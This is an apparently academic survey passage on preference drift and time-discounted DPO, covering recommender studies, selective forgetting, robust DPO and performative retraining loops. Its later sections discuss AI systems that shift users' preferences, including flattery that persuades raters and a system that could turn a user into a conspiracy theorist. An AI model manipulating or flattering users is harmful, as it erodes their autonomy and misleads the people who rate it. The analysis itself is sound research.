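Suppose preferences change on one prompt in ten. Over 100 steps, discounting with γ = 0.9 leaves an effective sample of 19 steps. This raises the variance about fivefold on the other 90% of prompts, where the old comparisons are still accurate.

Discounting can still be worthwhile on average. In the table below, the tenth of prompts that changed follow the running example, where A's win probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3 for the last 20 steps. On the other prompts, A's win probability stays at 0.7. Each prompt has one comparison per step, and the figures are mean squared errors in A's estimated win probability.

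| Method | Changed tenth | Other nine tenths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.162 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| γ = 0.9 on every prompt | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| γ = 0.9 only where preferences changed | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Discounting everything reduces the average error by more than a third but makes the estimates worse for 90% of prompts. If preferences had changed on fewer than about 6% of prompts, pooling would have had the lower average error. With ten comparisons per step, that threshold falls to about 0.6%, because the extra noise matters much less. Discounting only the changed prompts works far better than either method, but the developer has to know which prompts changed.

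#### Rare comparisons from early on

Partial drift does the most damage to subjects that developers covered once and never revisited. Suppose a company collects 500 safety comparisons during the first 10 of 100 steps, then only general ones. With γ = 0.95, the safety comparisons together have about the same weight as four new comparisons. With γ = 0.9, they have about 2% of the weight of one new comparison.

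The low weight of the older safety judgments matters mainly if newer comparisons conflict with them. For example, comparisons about ordinary requests may favor direct and complete answers, and a model could extend that preference to dangerous requests. With γ = 0.95, five new comparisons that had this effect would outweigh all 500 safety judgments.

The simplest remedy is to exempt the safety comparisons from the discount. This assumes that safety judgments don't go out of date, which is wrong if the company revises its rules on what the model may answer. Collecting a few safety comparisons in every period avoids that assumption and shows whether the old judgments still hold.

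### Modelling each user's drift

Koren's study is an early, large test of whether discounting helps when different people change in different ways. It used more than 100 million dated ratings from about half a million Netflix customers, made between late 1999 and late 2005. Each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings.

Koren first tried several exponential decay rates on two kinds of recommender. Accuracy improved as the decay became slower, and it was best with no decay. Koren's models also showed that customers changed their tastes and their use of the rating scale, so stable tastes don't explain this result. He writes that decay "loses too much signal along with the lost noise", explaining that many old preferences persisted and, more importantly, that old ratings helped to reveal patterns across customers and movies.

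Koren's alternative was to include the drift in the model and give every rating equal weight in the loss. The predicted rating is a sum of parts, most of which depend on the date t:

```
rating = overall mean + customer's bias(t) + movie's bias(t)
         + match between customer's tastes(t) and movie's traits
```

The model gives each customer's bias (a tendency to give high or low ratings) and each of their tastes a constant part, a gradual drift and an adjustment for a single day. Movie biases change only between periods of about ten weeks, and movie traits never change. With 200 taste dimensions, adding the dates reduced the root mean squared error from 0.8911 to 0.8799 stars. Koren notes that achievable errors on this test lie in a narrow range, so even a small reduction can matter. The dated model with only 10 dimensions was more accurate than a plain undated model with 200.

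The difference from NS-DPO is clearer in a second model, which predicts a customer's rating of one movie from their ratings of related movies. A rating's influence fades with the time between the two ratings, at a rate the model learns for each customer. However, the loss counts errors on old and new ratings equally. If someone liked two movies in the same week of 2001, that is still evidence that the movies appeal to similar people, even if their own tastes have changed since. A discounted loss would lose most of that evidence. Adding the dates reduced this model's error from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

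Time decay might not do as badly in preference optimization. Much of the change that Koren found was in how generously people rated. In a simple model that ignored tastes, accounting for gradual changes in customers' biases reduced the error by 0.004, and adding single-day adjustments reduced it by a further 0.013. A rater's generosity on a given day cancels out when they compare two responses. A language model also learns which responses resemble each other from its earlier training, so it relies less on old comparisons to learn this than a recommender that starts with only ratings. Koren's approach also requires knowing who gave each rating, which many preference datasets don't record. Still, the study shows that tastes can change over years without making time decay useful.

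### Forgetting only what has changed

PEARL, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's system for choosing responses, keeps old evidence except where its predictions go wrong. It describes each combination of user and response with 128 features and uses a matrix to record how much evidence it has in each direction of that feature space. Discounting the whole matrix would reduce confidence in every direction. Instead, when a prediction error is unusually large for a user, PEARL reduces confidence only along the features of the response it mispredicted, in proportion to the squared error. If a change affects 5 of the 128 directions, uniform discounting has to add roughly 25 times as much total uncertainty to have the same effect on those five.

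For the main test, the researchers trained the system on part of the PRISM ratings. They then inverted all the ratings of some users, so that each one's favorite response became their least favorite, and left the other users' ratings unchanged. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they inverted the ratings of half the users. Each figure is an average over 20 random seeds, measured after ten passes through the same interactions.

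| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Restart when average errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without the forgetting step | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.999 per interaction | 0.614 |
| Always pick the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Discount of 0.99 per interaction | 0.581 |
| Window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Window of 200 interactions | 0.544 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

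The faster discount and the windows did worse than no forgetting step, which agrees with Koren's finding. But this test discounted the confidence matrix, which controls how often the system tries uncertain responses, and not the training loss, which NS-DPO discounts. All the systems that kept learning retrained on at most the 2,000 most recent interactions, so even PEARL used a kind of window for its predictions.

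The test is also narrow because it covers only two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.999. A factor of 0.99 gives a nominal window of 100 interactions, fewer than the number of features, so poor results are not surprising. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy conclude that there is "no middle ground" between forgetting too little and too much, but they tried no values between these two.

The test doesn't quite match the method's motivating example either. In that example, a user starts to want detailed answers but cares about accuracy as much as before. The test inverts every rating from some users, which reverses all of their preferences, and leaves the other users unchanged. When the researchers inverted the ratings of a quarter of users instead of half, the forgetting step added only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

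The number of passes also matters. After a single pass with half the users inverted, PEARL beat always picking the highest predicted rating by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. With a quarter inverted, PEARL was 1.3 points behind. Users averaged only about three interactions each, so ten passes gave the system far more practice on each interaction than it would get in real use.

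In another test, the ratings of three quarters of users moved towards their inverted values over three passes and then stayed there. PEARL finished at 0.641, compared with 0.605 for always picking the highest predicted rating. But PEARL without its forgetting step reached 0.639, so nearly all of the advantage came from trying more alternatives for users whose ratings it predicted badly.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy chose not to test drift that continues forever at a constant rate. They call it unrealistic because preferences settle down after a period of change, but they give no data for this claim. It may be true of most individuals, although the average preference of a population can keep moving for years as new people join it. Their results therefore don't show how selective forgetting would handle the constant lag that a steady trend produces.

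A developer could adapt the idea to NS-DPO by checking, for each subject, whether a model trained on old comparisons predicts new ones less accurately than before. The developer would then apply discounting only to subjects where accuracy had fallen. Subjects with few new comparisons would be the hardest to check, and these include the rare subjects that a general discount harms most.

### When the raters change

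A change of raters can look exactly like a change of opinion. Suppose specialists prefer response A 80% of the time, general users prefer it 30% of the time, and neither group changes its mind. A company hires specialists as raters for 80 steps and general users for the next 20. The comparisons then have the same win probabilities as the running example, so the estimate is 0.36 with γ = 0.9 and 0.30 with a 20-step window.

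Whether these estimates are wrong depends on who uses the model. If all its users are general users, following the new raters is correct. If half of them are specialists, the right figure is 0.55. The company could get this figure by estimating each group's preference separately and then weighting the groups by their share of users:

```
0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55
```

This keeps every comparison at full weight, but the company needs to know which group each rater belongs to and how many of its users are in each group.

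Koren tested a similar explanation for a sudden rise in Netflix ratings in early 2004, when the average went from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Most customers had given their first rating in 2004 or later, and these newcomers might have been less demanding. But Koren also found a strong shift among customers who had given ratings before 2003, which ruled out newcomers as the main cause. Developers can run the same check by using only raters who were active both before and after an apparent change.

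The raters can change even when the set of accounts doesn't. Koren points out that several people in a household may share one account, so a sudden change of taste may just mean that someone else is choosing the movie. The same could happen when coworkers share a chatbot account.

### Methods that don't weight comparisons by age

Some methods prepare a model for changed preferences without using dates. *TPO* (2026) tries to make DPO robust to changes in the mix of groups and, separately, to changes in the prompts that people within a group send. A method that treats these changes separately could distinguish new raters or new subjects from new opinions, which discounting by age can't do.

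Xu and colleagues, who train for the worst case among preference distributions near the observed one, don't need group labels. One of their two methods, KLDPO, approximates the worst case by giving each comparison a weight that depends on how badly the model currently predicts it:

```
weight ∝ exp( loss / κ )
```

A smaller κ puts more weight on badly predicted comparisons. In the running example, KLDPO gives B's wins extra weight because they are the less expected result, and the estimate falls from the pooled 0.70 to 0.60 with κ = 1 and 0.52 with κ = 0.1. The estimate never falls below 0.50, however small κ is, so it cannot reach the current value of 0.30.

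Xu and colleagues tested this kind of robustness by training GPT-2 models on preferences that combined a fear score and an anger score, with most of the weight on fear. When they moved the weight towards anger in the evaluation, DPO got much worse, while both robust methods stayed stable. However, the error bound they prove for the robust methods shrinks more slowly as the sample size n grows, at a rate of n^(−1/4) compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO.

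In-context adaptation instead assumes that the developer has a few examples of what a particular person prefers now. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer on comparisons from many people. For a new person, the model reads a few of that person's choices and predicts the next one without retraining. If the person's preferences change, the model needs only new examples, though someone still has to decide how old an example can be.

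Sun and colleagues argue that choices alone are not enough for this, and add the time that people take to choose. In their model of decisions, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and the margin is

```
margin = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)
```

with choices coded as +1 and −1. They tested the idea on 42 people's choices between foods. With 16 examples from people outside the training set, adding response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71%.

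Their impossibility result is narrower than they suggest. The proof covers only a simple transformer with one linear layer, whereas ordinary Bradley-Terry estimation can recover margins from choices alone, given enough varied comparisons. Response times are also hard to collect reliably, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. For long chatbot answers, response times would probably reflect reading speed as well as strength of preference.

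Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, assume that only people's priorities change. An agent has several objectives, and the weights on them are hidden and vary with the context. The agent keeps a probability distribution over these weights, updates it from recent experience and acts on the result. In queueing, maze and control tasks where events changed the objectives, this agent did better after the change than agents with fixed weights. Cao and colleagues did not test the method on language models.

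A language model developer could use the same idea by scoring responses separately for helpfulness and safety, then estimating only the balance between the two from recent comparisons. This would take far less new data than relearning every preference, and old judgments about which answers are safe would remain fully useful. The approach would fail if people had changed their minds about what counts as safe, because the safety scores would then be out of date.

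## What happens when the model itself changes what users prefer?

In most of the examples so far, preferences would have changed the same way whichever model the developer had released. But people who use a chatbot every day may adapt to it, and their new standards then affect the next round of comparisons.

Suppose a company's assistant gives warm, reassuring answers. After some months, users find plain answers curt and favor warmer ones when they compare two responses. NS-DPO gives these recent comparisons the most weight, so the next model is even warmer, and users adapt to it too. In timestamped data, this loop looks the same as a change in taste that began outside the company.

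Son and colleagues assume that the model doesn't affect how preferences change, so in their analysis the newest comparisons are the best evidence of what users currently prefer. If earlier models helped change those preferences, the newest comparisons also reflect the most influence from those models. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) draws the same distinction for retraining in general.

Real drift probably has both causes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) represents the mix in each round with a number between 0 and 1. At 0, all of the change is a response to the deployed model, and at 1, all of it comes from outside.

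### A toy model of the loop

A simple calculation illustrates how a method's memory affects the loop. It isn't a description of real users. Let s be the amount of warmth that users like best and m the warmth of the deployed model:

```
users adapt:    s ← s + a (m − s)
retraining:     m = (weighted average of past s) + b
```

At each step, users' standard moves a fraction a of the way towards the model. Each retraining overshoots the average of their past standards by b. Overshooting is plausible because a comparison shows that users preferred the warmer answer, but not how much warmth would be too much.

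Suppose standards rise at a steady speed v and the training data have a mean age of L steps. The weighted average is then vL behind the current standard, so the model is only b − vL ahead of its users. They close a share a of that gap at each step:

```
v = a (b − vL)     →     v = ab / (1 + aL)
```

The table uses a = 0.1 and b = 1. Its last column shows a separate case, in which users don't adapt to the model and their standards rise by 0.02 per step for outside reasons.

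| Weighting | Mean age of data | Speed of self-caused drift | Self-caused drift after 1,000 steps | Lag behind outside drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.91 | 10 steps | 0.05 per step | about 50 | 0.2 |
| γ = 0.98 | 50 steps | 0.017 per step | about 17 | 1.0 |
| Pooling | keeps growing | 0.001 per step by step 1,000 | about 5 | 10 by step 1,000 |

With pooling, standards rise roughly as b·log t, so each tenfold increase in time adds about 2.3. A short memory tracks outside changes in preferences more closely, but it also amplifies the changes the model causes.

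A long memory also slows changes in preferences that have nothing to do with the model. If users adapt to the model and would also move at speed u without it, the combined speed is (u + ab)/(1 + aL). With no overshoot and u = 0.02, standards rise by 0.01 per step for L = 10 but by only about 0.003 for L = 50. Because the model reflects old standards, users who adapt to it move more slowly than they would have on their own.

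The drift in this toy model never ends because users have no standard of their own to return to. Suppose they also move a share r of the way back towards such a standard at each step. The drift then stops at a distance of ab/r from that standard, or 2 units for r = 0.05. This distance depends on r but not on L, so the memory, and therefore the choice of γ, affects only how soon users get there. They cover half the distance in about 25 steps for L = 10 and about 60 for L = 50.

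### When does repeated retraining settle?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces would return the same model.

They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

```
ε < k / S
```

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least k in every direction, and S limits how quickly its gradient can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εS/k. If that bound is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

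Without such a limit on influence, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. If a developer always retrains on the latest outcome, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Users who tire of each new model's style could produce a similar cycle. A longer memory helps here, because the average of all past outcomes approaches one half, which is also the prediction with the lowest loss. With γ = 0.95, the prediction would eventually oscillate within about 0.03 of one half.

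A stable model also isn't necessarily the best one to deploy. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias toward heads depends partly on the prediction. If the coin's own bias is 0.10 and a fifth of the predicted bias is added to it, the stable prediction is 0.10/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125, which then comes true. But a prediction of 0.10/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.167, has a lower loss because exaggerating the bias makes the coin more predictable. A developer who minimized loss after deployment could similarly favor a model that makes its users easier to predict.

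These results don't directly cover a language model trained with DPO, because the DPO loss flattens at large margins and a neural network's loss isn't convex. In a log-linear model, a penalty on large parameters would provide the required curvature. Weak influence may not always be necessary, since *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports an unconditional reduction from regret minimization to performative stability.

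#### When people's tastes have a memory

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data depend only on the current model. Tastes probably also depend on earlier models, because habits take time to change. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the population's next state depend on both its present state and the deployed model. If ε limits the sensitivity to each of these, retraining converges when

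```
ε (1 + S/k) < 1
```

This condition is stricter than the original theorem's. S can't be smaller than k, so ε must be below 1/2 even in the best case, rather than below 1. In the paper's example, the next state is 1 + ε × (current state) + ε × (model), and each new model equals the last state, so each retraining changes the model by 2ε times as much as the previous one. The change shrinks by 20% each time when ε = 0.4 and grows by 20% when ε = 0.6.

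Users in the toy model keep 90% of their previous standard at each step, so ε is at least 0.9 and the guarantee doesn't apply. Retraining can still settle, as it does in the version where users return to their own standard. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify the response they assume, let alone measure its sensitivity.

A developer can also keep the same model until the population has fully adapted to it, then retrain. In a simulation of loan applicants, this took fewer retrainings when applicants' responses to the model were weak or moderate, but more time overall. With preference data, a developer who waited would measure what users want after they have fully adapted, not what they wanted before.

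#### Strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is much stronger than people's own preferences. His starting point is

```
next score = stable part + β × current score
```

The stable part doesn't depend on the model, and β measures the feedback. For β between −1 and 1, scores settle at the stable part divided by 1 − β. With β = 0.9, feedback makes every score ten times as large as its stable part, but people's ranking is the same as it would have been without the model.

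At β = 1, scores increase by the stable part at every retraining and never settle. The overshoot in the toy model accumulates in the same way. With squared loss, a strong enough penalty on large scores makes them converge for any positive β. Without the penalty, the same recursion holds for log-odds under the logistic loss, so it could describe Bradley-Terry margins.

The original ranking is guaranteed to be preserved only if feedback is equally strong for all responses. Suppose the stable part is 2 for an accurate answer and 1 for a flattering one, but the feedback strength β is 0.5 for accuracy and 0.8 for flattery. Retraining is stable, and the scores settle at 4 for the accurate answer and 5 for the flattering one, so the flattering answer ranks first even though people originally preferred the accurate one.

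Hardt also finds that keeping old data slows convergence when language models train partly on text from earlier models. If each training set is half real text and half text from the latest model, the gap between the model's distribution and the real one halves every round. If the developer instead adds equal amounts of both to a growing pool, halving the gap eventually requires about quadrupling the total number of rounds.

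### Whose preferences should count?

Convergence results don't settle whether a developer should accept the preferences that the loop produces. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in a model where an AI system's actions can change the reward function a person uses to judge it. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

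| Objective | Preferences that count | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current ones at each moment | Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy later |
| Final reward | The ones the person ends up with | Any influence that the person approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | The ones the person started with | Holding people to preferences they would have outgrown |
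| Natural shifts reward | The ones the person would have had without the AI | Some undesirable influence, and little help in improving on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided they change as they would without the AI | No influence, even if it helps, and often no action at all |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait |
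| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Whatever that set favors, which may include changing the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Only what all of them like at least as much as no AI, which may be nothing |

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Seeing them is worth −100 under his original preferences, but once they have changed his views, each further showing is worth +100. The total over three steps is +100, so real-time reward favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Initial reward avoids this if Bob starts out uninterested. But if he already believes the theories, initial reward favors keeping him that way, and even drawing him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodic retraining may not undo it, because Bob may again say that he wants to stay as he is.

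Son and colleagues place NS-DPO closest to the privileged and initial reward settings, because it privileges the preferences people have at training time and the model then stays fixed.

If a developer repeats the training every month, each new model favors the latest preferences, including any that the previous model encouraged. NS-DPO doesn't reward a model for changing people's preferences, but over many rounds the models can still follow changes they caused. The comparisons used for training may also reward a model for influencing the raters. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, so training can favor flattery or an authoritative tone that persuades them.

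#### For and against following present preferences

The case for following present preferences is strongest when people have learned something. If a policy has changed, comparisons that favored the old answer are now wrong, whether or not people learned of the change from a chatbot. Autonomy is another reason to follow present preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food anyway. An assistant that always obeyed the first request would deny her the right to change her mind.

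Alice's assistant may have helped change her preferences. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, soothing her health concerns could score better than encouraging good habits. Her satisfaction would be real, though her earlier self might call this manipulation. Habituation is a milder problem. Users can come to prefer warm answers simply by getting used to them, without being persuaded that such answers are better. Their new preference is then little evidence that the warmer model serves them better.

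Rewards alone don't show whether influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same rewards can make the influence on Bob seem desirable, as it might in education or therapy. A discount factor can't make this distinction either, because it gives a judgment based on new evidence the same weight as an equally old one based on habit.

Whether present preferences are a good training target depends largely on whether people would still endorse the change if they knew what had caused it. For factual questions, they usually would, so present preferences are a sensible target. Present preferences are a weaker guide to tone, length or agreement with the user, especially when recent models have moved in the same direction as the ratings.

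### Does using a model change people's ratings?

Evidence on this question is still thin. Chen and colleagues found that individual Chatbot Arena voters chose "both are bad" more often over time, which would fit habituation to better answers. But news, practice at voting or experience with other chatbots could also have made them pickier, and there was no comparison group of people who hadn't used the models. There was also little sign in the votes that any such habituation changed which answers won.

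The study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues gives some evidence that immediate judgments differ from later ones. Relevance ratings changed most often, in 54 of 71 cases, and fell in 36 of those 54. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 of the 23 cases where they changed. Interviews suggested that people revised their views after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere. One participant who followed a chatbot's recipe needed help from YouTube and got less food than expected.

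These results are statistically weak. Of the five ratings, only trust had a p-value below 0.05 (0.045). If nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068, which suggests the test effectively compared only a few participants.

The study concerns how people revise their judgment of a particular answer, not how their standards shift towards the model's behavior, so it doesn't provide an estimate of a in the toy model. It does show that it matters whether someone judged the advice before or after acting on it, which the date alone doesn't record. With monthly time steps, NS-DPO would usually give an immediate rating and a rating two days later the same weight, even if the person had acted on the advice in between. A developer who trusts the later judgments more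 would have to record which ones were made after the person used the advice.

### Telling the two kinds of drift apart

Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence on a person's preferences relative to how those preferences would have changed without the system. A developer can approximate that baseline by withholding the new model from a randomly chosen group of users. Both this group and the users who get the model judge the same saved pairs of responses before the release and again some months later.

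Suppose each group chooses the warmer answer 50% of the time at first. Later, people with the new model choose it 62% of the time and people without it 54%. Outside change accounts for 4 points of the first group's 12-point increase, and the new model for the other 8. With 1,000 independent judgments per group, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 2.2 points.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already differ from those who don't. The estimate could still be too low, since people without the new model may use similar ones or pick up new expectations from friends. It also measures the effect of replacing one model with another, rather than the effect of using AI compared with using none.

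If only one group re-rates the saved pairs, the results can't show why its judgments changed. Rating the pairs may itself change people's judgments. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues became more critical of the chatbot's affirming tone because the repeated questions drew attention to it. If both groups answer the same questions equally often, comparing them cancels out much of this effect.

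A developer could measure adaptation more directly by randomly assigning users to two groups and giving each a version of the model that differs in some harmless trait, such as answer length. Suppose the versions differ by 2 units on a length scale, and after five steps the groups' preferred lengths differ by 0.5 units. The gap in preferences is then a quarter of the gap between the versions, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.06 per step in the toy model. If the groups' preferences don't diverge at all, drift caused by the model is probably not a concern for that trait.

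Without a comparison group, a developer might try to estimate the feedback, β, from the retraining history. In Hardt's model, two successive retrainings are enough. If a score rises by 0.40 and then by 0.32, β is 0.32/0.40 = 0.8. But Hardt notes that this calculation no longer identifies the feedback if the environment also drifts, which is when a developer would want to use NS-DPO. For example, the score would rise by the same amounts if β were 0.6 and an outside change added 0.08 to the second rise.

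If self-caused drift is large, the developer could reserve a fixed share w of the total weight for comparisons from before the release. In the toy model, this stops the drift at b/w, or 5 units for w = 0.2, however short the memory is for the rest of the data. But the old comparisons also keep the model from fully adapting when standards change for good reasons. After an outside change of 10 units, they would pull the model 2 units towards the old standard. Fresh judgments from people who haven't used the model avoid this problem because they include the outside change, but such people become harder to find as the model spreads.
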